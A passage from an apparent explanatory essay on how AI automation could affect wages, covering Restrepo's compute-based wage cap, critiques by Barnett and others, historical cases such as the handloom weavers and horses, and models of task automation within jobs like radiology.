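| 500 | $8,944 | $8.94 | $44.72 | 50% |
| 5,000 | $49,193 | $8.94 | $44.72 | 9% |
| 500,000 | $4.5 million | $8.94 | $44.72 | 0.1% |

Between 100 and 500 units, people do all the repairs and machines do all the research, as Ricardo would predict. Each extra unit of compute makes repairs scarcer relative to research, so wages rise. At 500 units, an hour of human repairs costs $44.72, the same amount 5 units of compute could earn in research. Beyond that point, using compute for repairs is also profitable.

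Suppose people still did all the repairs when the economy had 500,000 units of compute. An hour of repairs would earn about $1,414 because repairs would be so scarce, while the 5 units of compute needed to replace that hour would earn about $1.41 in research because research would be so plentiful. At those prices, any firm could earn about 1,000 times as much from some of its compute by moving it into repairs. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example never required both countries to specialise, and that a large enough country makes both goods itself and sets their relative price. In Maria's example, the owners of the many machines are like the large country.

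Once machines do both kinds of work, output in the example is $8.94 × (compute + 5 × hours of human work). Compute and labour now add to output separately, as in the earlier formula for full automation, so an hour of work adds only as much output as the compute it saves would. Restrepo shows that this happens for any original economy with constant returns to scale. If some work is supplementary, output also includes a term for the supplementary work people do.

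### What the wage formula implies

In the long run, Restrepo's formula for pay is

wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replicate an hour of the work

If a unit of compute earns $2 and copying an hour of someone's work takes 5 units, their hourly wage can't exceed $10. People who can do several kinds of work earn the most where they save the most compute, so comparative advantage still operates in the model, and everyone in the example ends up doing repairs. People doing supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the cap, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable. Musicians or judges might therefore keep their jobs indefinitely, but their pay would not rise with the economy.

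If better algorithms cut the compute needed for that hour from 5 units to 1, the cap falls from $10 to $2, unless compute becomes more valuable. If the same improvement happened in every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce five times as much, so it would earn $10 and the cap would stay at $10. In the research and repairs example, the same improvement in repairs alone raises the value of a unit of compute from $8.94 to $20, and the wage falls from $44.72 to $20. So workers lose when AI improves faster at their work than at everything else.

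AI is currently improving fastest at desk work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more conservative rate of fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, and a $10 cap on pay for an hour of desk work would fall to about 16 cents in three years. Food and housing prices would not fall to match, because AI does not yet grow much food or build many houses. More capable AI may also need much more compute, which would slow the fall in the cap.

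*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a similar result from a different model. Firms can choose between AI and the workers it can replace, so the two must cost the same. Competition keeps the price of AI equal to the cost of producing it. That cost can therefore determine these workers' pay even if the AI industry employs few people.

Restrepo assumes that an hour of human work and the compute that replaces it are interchangeable. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving workers and AI separate abilities to produce and to coordinate others. A person with exactly the same abilities as the AI earns what it costs to rent one machine. Someone who is worse at producing but better at coordinating can earn more, even when the AI is far better in every field of production, because a good coordinator makes a team of machines more productive. In one simulation,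 as the AI improves, people who were good at producing lose their jobs, while coordinators move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs at lower wages.

Comparative advantage can also fail to determine who does each task within a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes how a person may lose a step they do more efficiently than AI because of the steps on either side. Suppose an analyst needs 4 minutes to format a table by hand, or 6 minutes to instruct an AI and check its work. Considered alone, formatting should stay with the analyst. But if AI already collects the data and writes the summary, and the analyst spends 5 minutes checking each, the job takes the analyst 14 minutes with formatting done by hand. If AI did all three steps, the analyst might need only one 8-minute check, so AI gets the formatting as well.

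### Why average wages rise while the labour share vanishes

Restrepo finds that total wages in the AGI economy are never lower than before any automation. To prove this, he imagines moving 1% of workers into a zone without AGI, where they produce things as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1% of what the old economy paid in wages. In a competitive economy, no such rearrangement can raise total output, so these workers must already be producing at least that much outside the zone. Since pay equals marginal product, they must also be earning at least that much. Likewise, the wage in the example rises from $20 to $44.72 and never falls below $20.

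The proof concerns the average, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gain. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, so it doesn't rule out a pay cut for workers whose wages have already risen through partial automation. Suppose machines could do research but not repairs until compute had reached 5,000 units. By then, repairers would be earning $141 an hour. A breakthrough that allowed machines to do repairs would immediately cut their wage to $44.72, a fall of 68%, even though output would rise by 74%.

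Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition by what holds back automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If firms have plenty of compute but are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can cause a sudden drop in wages like the repairers'. An actual transition could mix the two.

Labour's share of income shrinks because the amount of human work stays fixed while compute grows. The share can't exceed the compute needed to match all human work, divided by the sum of that compute and all machine compute. Restrepo measures compute in flops, or calculations per second. By the estimates he cites, the world's computers managed about 10^15 flops in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007, and now have a peak capacity of about 10^21. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18.

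Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times today's machine capacity, so this limit does not yet constrain workers' share of income. If machine capacity doubled every year, it would match humanity's in about 16 to 23 years, when workers could receive at most half of income. Ten years after that, the maximum would be about 0.1%. At the 10^54 flops that Restrepo cites as a possible long-run figure, it would be less than one part in 10^26. These calculations assume that replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does. If machines can do the same work with less, the maximum would fall sooner.

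The result also depends on machines eventually being able to do every bottleneck task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if machines can never do some essential physical work, labour can keep a constant share of income. In its numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and workers receive half of income between those dates. The dates come from very rough figures, including a workforce of only half a million people.

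### Copies, scarce resources and slower chips

Barnett objects that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. He points out that anyone can find a job if they are willing to work for almost nothing, so the important question is whether the job pays enough to buy food. Restrepo's formula supports him, since the wage is positive at every value of α but can be arbitrarily small for a particular skill. When Restrepo writes that AGI does not make labour redundant, he means that human work would still have a price.

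AI workers can also be copied, unlike Ricardo's countries. The secretary in Smith's example has a job because the venture capitalist can't hire a copy of himself. If he could rent copies that typed faster than the secretary and cost less, the secretary would have to charge less than a copy to keep the job. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that break down with strong AI. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier AI agent at once, or billions of copies of more efficient agents. The upper figure for frontier agents is about the size of the American workforce, and each copy could work around the clock.

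Copying does not push wages all the way to zero, though, because every copy needs compute to run. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that agents are best thought of as a technology for turning compute into cognitive work. On this view, the supply of compute limits how much cognitive work agents can do, and the market for compute anchors the price of that work. Smith is right that finite compute keeps human work worth something, but that alone doesn't show it will pay a living wage.

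Economists have mostly criticised Restrepo's claim that average wages won't fall. In *Discussion*, a response to the model at the conference where he presented it, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question its assumption of constant returns to scale in labour and compute. Rare earth minerals, for example, could limit growth however much labour and compute there is. People also spend their money differently as they get richer, for instance on more healthcare and entertainment, which the assumption rules out. They are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would gain, since wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop workers receiving their marginal product.

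They also doubt Restrepo's definition of AGI. Sport is valuable partly because humans are competing, so it is hard to see what would count as replicating an athlete's work. This matters little for growth, because machines need to do only enough tasks to keep output expanding.

If Thompson and colleagues are right to doubt that compute will keep growing quickly, people will stay cheaper than machines for longer. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and although specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by 50% a year. Epoch AI's more recent figure for the cost of running AI models is a fall of about 47% every quarter. Installing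 a vision system in a workplace involves other costs, but the figure weakens the case for a slow transition.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reject the argument that people could always break away into a zone without AGI and recreate the old economy. On their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Fradkin calls it "a ridiculous argument". Benzell points out that people would need wood and other resources, which a powerful AI economy might use up first. Investors might also stop buying tools for people when building robots pays better. Benzell still gives a roughly 70% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, so he mainly objects to the claim that good wages are guaranteed.

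### Why Restrepo and Barnett disagree

Restrepo and Barnett both assume that AI could do all the work people do, that pay equals marginal product, and that human labour ends up with a tiny share of income. They reach opposite conclusions about wages mostly because the economy in Barnett's model also depends on land and on equipment that may be slow to build.

Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if some other scarce resource limits output, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for it. He expects the effect to be limited, since AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages and scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labour. But Barnett's formula shows that people without land could still become poorer. Suppose workers initially receive $60 of every $100 of output and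 landowners $10. After the thousandfold expansion of labour and capital described earlier, with technology unchanged, landowners receive $5,000 and human workers $30. Human wages and rents together have risen from $70 to $5,030, although workers' pay has halved.

Equipment raises a similar problem. Restrepo's model has no capital apart from compute, so it leaves out the possibility that AI workers multiply faster than the vehicles and buildings they share with people, or that cheap robots draw investment away from the tools people use. In the robot example with invented prices, the wage fell from $30 to $3 as robots became cheaper, without any shortage of land. Workers in a separate zone could earn $30 again only if each could bring $100,000 of equipment and pay the old return on it. Few investors would lend on those terms when investing in robots returns far more.

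Technological progress supports Restrepo's more optimistic view of wages, at least for a while. When he extends his model so that compute also does scientific research, technology grows at the rate of compute growth divided by β, which is larger the faster new ideas become harder to find. Better technology makes everything more productive, so his formula implies that wages grow at the same rate as technology. If compute grew 30% a year and β were 3, wages would grow 10% a year and output 40%. Labour's share of output would still go to zero. But Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, and the physical limits that make Barnett pessimistic about the very long run apply to compute too, since even 10^54 flops is a ceiling.

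Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages after full automation could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. Restrepo and Barnett disagree about much the same factors. Over the next few decades, when land is unlikely to run short, they disagree mainly about equipment. Barnett has since become more definite about wages, and in *Life after work* (2025) he, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil expect full automation to make wages collapse even as living standards rise sharply.

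Even if Restrepo is right about the average wage, whether most people could live on their wages depends on how much compute it takes to replace each of them. Suppose a unit of compute earns $2, and replacing an hour of work takes 100 units for one worker in ten and 2 units for each of the others. The average wage is then $23.60 an hour, but nine workers in ten earn $4.

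## Why did earlier automation not leave most people without work, and could AI differ?

Optimists about wages usually point to the past. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801. Today about 1% are. Machinery, fertiliser and imported food removed most farming jobs, but the farm workers' descendants found other work at far better pay. On Allen's figures, the average British worker's real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) was two and a half times as high in 1900 as in 1780, and it has multiplied several times since.

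People have worried about labour-saving machines for centuries. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects, as Chicago Booth Review recounts in *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes called this worry "technological unemployment". He thought the problem would be temporary, and expected people to be so rich by 2030 that they would work only about 15 hours a week. Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as much as he expected, but full-time employees still work more than twice those hours.

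In 1965 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, forecast that machines would be able to do every human job within 20 years. His prediction and Keynes's both failed, for different reasons. The growth Keynes foresaw arrived, but people kept finding uses for more work. Nobody built Simon's machines, so his mistake isn't evidence of how they would affect wages. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is an intermediate case, since AI now does part of their work but hospitals are short of them.

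### Why saving labour does not use up the work

An example from Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* helps explain the lump-of-labour fallacy. Better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Suppose there were 100 stocking makers and wages were the only cost. The price falls to a quarter, so customers spend half as much on stockings even though they buy twice as many. Only 50 stocking makers keep their jobs, but the money customers save is enough to pay 50 people to make something else.

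Ricardo had no doubt that people would want something else. He quoted Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for comforts and ornaments seems to have no limit. If stocking sales had risen more than fourfold, the trade would even have needed extra workers. But his argument depends on human workers making the other goods people want. If machines made those too, the money would go to the machines' owners.

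Mechanizing cotton spinning created more work in weaving. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). Cotton grew from about 1% of British output in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–13. People still wove the cheap yarn on handlooms at home, so thousands of workers, many of them former spinners, became weavers. In the best years weavers may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

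### What happened to the weavers

Then manufacturers mechanised weaving as well. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee that a week's earnings had bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds by 1818–25. By the 1830s weavers also worked longer hours, perhaps 14 to 16 a day, six days a week.

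Few handloom weavers were unemployed. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, so anybody who counted only jobs would have missed the disaster. By 1820 cotton factories paid better than weaving at home, but they employed just 11,000 weavers. Spinning was already largely mechanical, and no other industry was booming. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline, but with so few factory jobs available, this can't have mattered much before the 1820s.

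The power loom probably wasn't the only cause of the handloom weavers' troubles. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820, one for every 17 handloom weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Handloom weaving was easy to learn, and tens of thousands of newcomers were entering the trade while the price of cloth fell. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the machine, but on either account the weavers' problem was that they had no better work to move to.

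### Why Ricardo changed his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his book and wrote that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief.

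Ricardo argued from an example in which a capitalist has £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 pays workers who produce food and other necessities. The workers produce £15,000 worth a year, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine.

| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
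| Money to pay workers | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Yearly output of necessities | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner is no worse off, and may gain once the machine makes goods cheaper. But the money available for wages has fallen by 58%, and most of the workers have lost their jobs. Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, calls this capital-biased technological change, which can lower wages while raising national output.

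Ricardo still opposed any attempt to discourage machines. He expected owners to save more as goods became cheaper, and their new capital to employ the redundant workers again in time. He added that inventions usually spread gradually, and that capital would go abroad if Britain discouraged the use of machines. Capital invested in machinery at home would always create some demand for labour, he wrote, because machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That was a safe assumption in 1821, but in a letter the same year he wrote that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work.

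### How long did workers wait?

Allen argues that the whole British working class, not only the weavers, waited a long time for substantial wage gains. Between 1780 and 1840, a period long enough to span a whole working life, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He calls the first period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

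On his account, the new inventions made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share of income fell from about 60% to about half. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and eventually the country had enough machinery for further growth to raise wages too. This resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model, with investment catching up after two generations.

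In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes the size of the gap. He uses newer national accounts to estimate that output per worker rose about 39% between 1780 and 1840, while real earnings rose 18% on Allen's price index. Labour's share hardly changes in these data, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The two accounts differ mainly because cotton cloth and other manufactures became cheaper much faster than food, on which workers spent most of their pay. Workers' earnings bought little more bread, but employers still paid out about the same share of the value of their output.

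Crafts therefore sees slow productivity growth where Allen sees a shift of income towards owners. *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, instead attributes the pause to population growth so fast that it held wages down. This study and Crafts's work make it hard to treat early industrial Britain as proof that machines can depress wages across a whole economy. The weavers are still good evidence that machines and crowding together can ruin a large occupation for the rest of its members' working lives.

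### Displacement and new tasks

Wages eventually rose because several forces worked against displacement. Machines made goods cheaper, which raised demand for the work people still did, as cheap yarn raised demand for weaving. Investment gave each worker more equipment. People also found work in new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this last force the reinstatement effect because it brings labour back into production. They show that it always raises the labour share and the demand for labour.

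A hypothetical example shows how the forces combine. Suppose customers spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so workers receive 60% of income. If output is $100 per hour of work, the wage is $60 an hour. If machines then take over ten of the human tasks, labour's share drops to 50%.

| | Output rises by 10% | Output rises by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wage after automation | $55 | $65 |
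| Wage after ten new human tasks replace ten old machine tasks | $66 | $78 |

The wage falls unless automation raises output by at least 20%. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that fall short of this, displacing many workers for little gain in productivity. New tasks restore the labour share, and the wage is then higher in both columns.

In the United States, these compensating forces weakened well before today's AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to automation taking over workers' tasks faster, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks for workers and slower productivity growth.

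### How much of today's work is new?

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The estimate is based on an index of about 35,000 occupational titles that census clerks use to classify people's descriptions of their own jobs. The Census Bureau adds a title when enough people describe a job that fits no existing one. The researchers compared successive editions of the index to find when titles were added, such as "Airplane designer" (1950), "Mental-health counselor" (1970), "Technician, fingernail" (2000) and "Cybersecurity analyst" (2018).

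The figure is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 40% of the titles in an occupation were new, the researchers assumed that 40% of its workers held them. When they checked this method against the full 1940 census, the number of workers in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of new titles, so the true figure may be lower than 60%. Many new titles also name a speciality within older work. For example, people counselled the distressed and recommended wines long before the index included counsellors and sommeliers.

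The study's other findings matter more for AI. The researchers compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. A 1976 patent for processing mail automatically counted as automation of mail handlers' work, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians. New job titles appeared in occupations with a lot of augmentation. Automation produced no new titles and reduced employment in the occupations it affected. To test whether innovation was the cause, the researchers used breakthroughs to predict patents two decades later, and found the same pattern.

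The new work came from other inventions and rising demand, including demand for personal care from an ageing population, rather than from automation itself. Much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs from 1940 to 1980, but since then it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. As new middle-paid work declined for workers without a college education, low-paid service jobs replaced most of it.

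### Can a smaller labour share mean higher pay?

Even without new tasks, automation can raise the average wage if output grows enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, David Autor and B. N. Kausik ask how far the labour share can fall before wages fall too. They assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, so the wage is the labour share (λ) times output per hour, and output per hour depends only on λ, technology and capital per hour of work (k). They prove that, for a given level of technology, the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on k.

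When automation lowers the labour share, workers receive a smaller part of output, but output rises because the technology gets more out of the available capital. Wages are highest at the labour share where a further 1% cut in the share would raise output by 1%, so that the two effects cancel. More automation raises wages while the share is above that level and lowers them once it is below.

The simplest case has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour. The wage is then proportional to λ × k^(1−λ), and the best labour share is 1 ÷ ln k. With $200 of capital for each hour worked in a year, the formula gives these figures:

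| Labour share | Output per hour | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| 19% | 73.1 | 13.9 |
| 10% | 117.7 | 11.8 |
| 5% | 153.5 | 7.7 |

The wage peaks when workers receive about 19% of output. It then falls, although it is still above its starting level at 5%.

Autor and Kausik fit a more general version to American data for 1954–2019 and to data for ten European countries and Japan for 1995–2021 (2020 for Japan). They estimate that a fall in the labour share raises wages in all twelve countries, least in Italy and most in Denmark. In the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall raises the wage by about 2.4%. The American labour share fell by about 0.1% a year on average, which would add roughly 0.24 percentage points a year to wage growth. They estimate that this accounted for about 16% of real wage growth over the period, and that most of the rest came from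 better technology and more capital per worker. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

They acknowledge several limits. The result assumes competition, so if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, wages fall. It concerns average pay, which may rise while pay in some sectors drops. A falling labour share also makes incomes more unequal, because few people own much capital. They contrast Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund for its citizens, with mineral-rich countries where a few people control the wealth.

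Another weakness of the estimates is that the conclusion that actual labour shares are too high depends partly on the unit used to measure capital, although the theorem holds in any unit. In the formula, a change in the labour share has no effect on output when k is exactly 1, whether that means one dollar of capital or a thousand. If the $200 in the example is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, the simple formula implies that a higher labour share always raises wages. The formula also implies very large gains from automation. In the table, cutting labour's share from 60% to 19% multiplies output almost ninefold with no additional capital. The American share has moved within a much narrower range, falling from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019 on one official measure, so the data can't show what would happen at 5%.

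### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that new technology might displace workers as engines had displaced horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee write in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. The telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach, but trains also brought more goods to town, which horses had to haul from the station. Engines then replaced horses in cities and on farms, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. Extrapolating from the 60 years of growth before 1900 would not have predicted this decline.

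A horse's equivalent of a subsistence wage is the cost of its feed and stabling. Once engines could do the same work for less, farmers stopped replacing their horses, even though horses could do things engines couldn't, such as graze, breed and find their way home. In Ricardo's chapter on machinery, horses replace men. A farmer with 100 men finds it profitable to feed horses with the food that had kept 50 of them. Ricardo thought the displaced men might find work in manufacturing or domestic service if the farm's output grew enough. Horses had no other work to move into when engines replaced them.

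In *The race between machines and humans*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex activities. This is the best-known reply to the comparison between workers and horses. People can also use new machines themselves. A farmer can drive a tractor, which multiplied what an hour of farm work produced. Both replies explain the last two centuries well, but they depend on machines being unable to learn the new activities and on the tractor needing a driver.

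Others reply that people, unlike horses, own property and vote. This is a good reason to expect that the human population would not shrink as the horse population did, but it concerns people's income from sources other than work. Another difference would do more to support wages. Rich people may want other people to serve them, teach them or play music for them, whereas few of those who grew rich from engines spent the money on horses.

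### Who would do the new tasks?

New tasks support wages only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models why such tasks have tended to keep appearing. Automation makes labour cheaper, which gives firms less reason to automate further and more reason to invent tasks in which people are useful, so the economy tends to return to a steady balance between automation and new tasks. But if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, every task in the model is eventually automated. Falling wages can't restore the balance if a machine is still cheaper at any wage a person could live on.

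The delay between the invention of a task and its automation therefore matters as much as the number of new tasks. Suppose again that customers spend equally on 100 tasks. Each year inventors create two new ones, which displace the two oldest, and it takes 30 years before machines can do a new task. People then do 60 of the 100 tasks and receive 60% of income. If the delay falls to five years, they do only ten and receive 10%. Inventors would have to create 12 new tasks a year to bring the number back to 60. Otherwise, output per hour would have to rise sixfold to keep the wage where it was. With no delay, new tasks would not raise wages, however many there were.

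In the past, automating new work took a long time because engineers had to design a machine for each job. Spinners who turned to weaving had roughly a generation of good pay before power looms spread. A general-purpose AI needs no redesign, and once one copy has learned a new task, every copy can do it, while each human recruit has to train separately. The Census Bureau added "Artificial intelligence specialist" to its index of occupations in 2000, and OpenAI's agents already do part of that specialist's work, though this is only one occupation and an unusually easy one for AI to learn. Barnett expects AGI to take on new tasks as readily as old ones, so he gives the historical record little weight.

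If AI could only reason, machines would be slow to take over new manual work, such as servicing wind turbines, until robots caught up. But people would then move from offices into physical jobs, the reverse of the trend for most of the twentieth century, and could crowd those jobs as newcomers crowded handloom weaving.

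## When AI takes over part of a job, does the worker gain or lose?

Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. A physician in training wrote in The New Republic that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

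Ten years later, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology jobs were open, about a fifth of them for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

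Radiologists now use AI, but it does only part of their job. Drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, the economist Joshua Gans wrote in 2025 that most tools looked for a single finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. He also reported that radiologists spent only about a third of their time reading scans, and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and adjusting the way technicians carried out scans. Some tools add work because radiologists have to check which of the software's detections are false, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

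### Why losing tasks can make a worker more valuable

Automating some of a job's tasks can raise the value of the rest if the tasks depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the same idea in 1993 to explain why small differences in skill can make large differences in output.

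The worker in the model has a fixed number of hours and divides them among the tasks that machines don't do. Suppose there are ten hours and five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the five qualities multiplied together. The worker does best by spending two hours on each task, for an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If a machine does two of the tasks at quality 2, the worker can spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on each of the other three, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 3.33 × 3.33 × 3.33, or about 148. Even if the machine does those two tasks at quality 1, half as well as the worker did, output rises to about 37.

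| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Output if machine quality is 2 | Output if machine quality is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 39 | 78 | 391 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 37 | 148 | 3,704 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 200 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 160 | 100,000 |
| 5 | None | 1 | 32 | 100,000 |

The value of automating one task depends on how many others the machine already does, so firms may automate several tasks at once. Suppose each unit of output sells for $1 and a machine of quality 2 rents for $60 a task. Automating one, two or three tasks adds $46, $116 or $168 of output, which is less than the rent of $60, $120 or $180. If the rent falls to $50 a task, automating one task still loses money, but automating three adds $168 of output for $150 in rent. A small fall in rent therefore takes the firm from automating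 no tasks to automating three. If firms compete for workers, the worker's pay then rises from $32 to $50, which is the $200 of total output less the $150 in rent.

The example probably exaggerates the gain. A lawyer who spends five times as long with a client rarely gives advice five times as good. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating two tasks at the worker's original quality would roughly double output instead of multiplying it by 4.6. The model also leaves out the time people spend checking the machine's work, which is Langlotz's complaint.

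### When the machine reaches the last task

The quality-10 column shows how the worker's gain can end. A machine of quality 10 does each task as well as a person who spends the whole day on it. If it can do only four of the tasks, the firm produces 100,000 with the worker and nothing without one. Once it can also do the fifth at that quality, the firm produces 100,000 with or without the worker. If the machine rents for $50 a task, no firm will then pay the worker more than $50 a day, just as the cost of compute caps wages in Restrepo's model. The worker's position weakens even before then, because if the machine could do the fifth task at quality 8, the worker would add only 20,000.

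Firms also gain the most when they automate a job's last task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares two jobs in which automating one more task would cost $10 million. Suppose 100 people do each job and each earns $100,000 a year. If that task is the only one left, automating it saves the firm the whole $10 million payroll every year. If workers still have 19 other equally long tasks, automating it frees a twentieth of their time, worth $500,000 a year.

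Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, although consultants use AI much more. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and a long-haul driver's job is mostly driving, since other people usually do the loading and logistics. A reader commenting on Imas's essay warned that office workers may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

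### What holds a job together?

The O-ring example assumes that the remaining tasks stay with the same worker. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, examine when this would happen. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task alone while a person does only the other. They call the job a weak bundle if the employer can separate the tasks cheaply and a strong bundle if separating them costs too much.

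Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* quotes the three economists on what makes a job's tasks costly to separate. One person may have to accept liability for all the tasks, doing one task may improve performance at another, or all the tasks may need the same background knowledge. A radiologist's job has all three features, because the radiologist signs the diagnosis, learns from the surgeon what to look for, and knows the patient's history.

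Suppose an employee earns $50 an hour and spends four hours a day preparing figures and four discussing them with clients. AI could prepare the figures for $20 a day, which saves $180 a day if the employer can cut the job to half-time. But the employer would also have to explain each client's circumstances to the AI, check its work and insure against its mistakes. If these extra tasks cost $250 a day, it is cheaper for the employee to keep doing both parts of the job. If they cost $30, splitting the job saves $150 a day.

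Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* retells Garicano's example of an imaginary historian who knows everything about 13 May 1775. The trouble of coordinating with the specialists on 12 and 14 May would far outweigh any benefit from such expertise. Working with an AI takes far less coordination, so AI can weaken the bundle of tasks that makes up a job as well as do the tasks. Princeton's summary of a talk by Garicano describes the danger that AI does more and more of the tasks until only "shells of jobs remain". More people can do what is left, so pay collapses. A messy, unpredictable job isn't always safe either. A receptionist's visitors all want something different, but a kiosk can handle most of them because few requests are difficult.

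Employers can also widen jobs. In Gans's model (*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, 2026), automation splits a job if the machine has a standardised interface, and can widen it if operating the machine takes knowledge that the worker already has. Keeping a senior job intact can eliminate a junior one. A law partner who knows the case may review documents with AI instead of asking a trainee, and the trainee's job disappears while the partner's stays intact. This matters for young workers, whose employment is much debated.

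### Which tasks the machine takes

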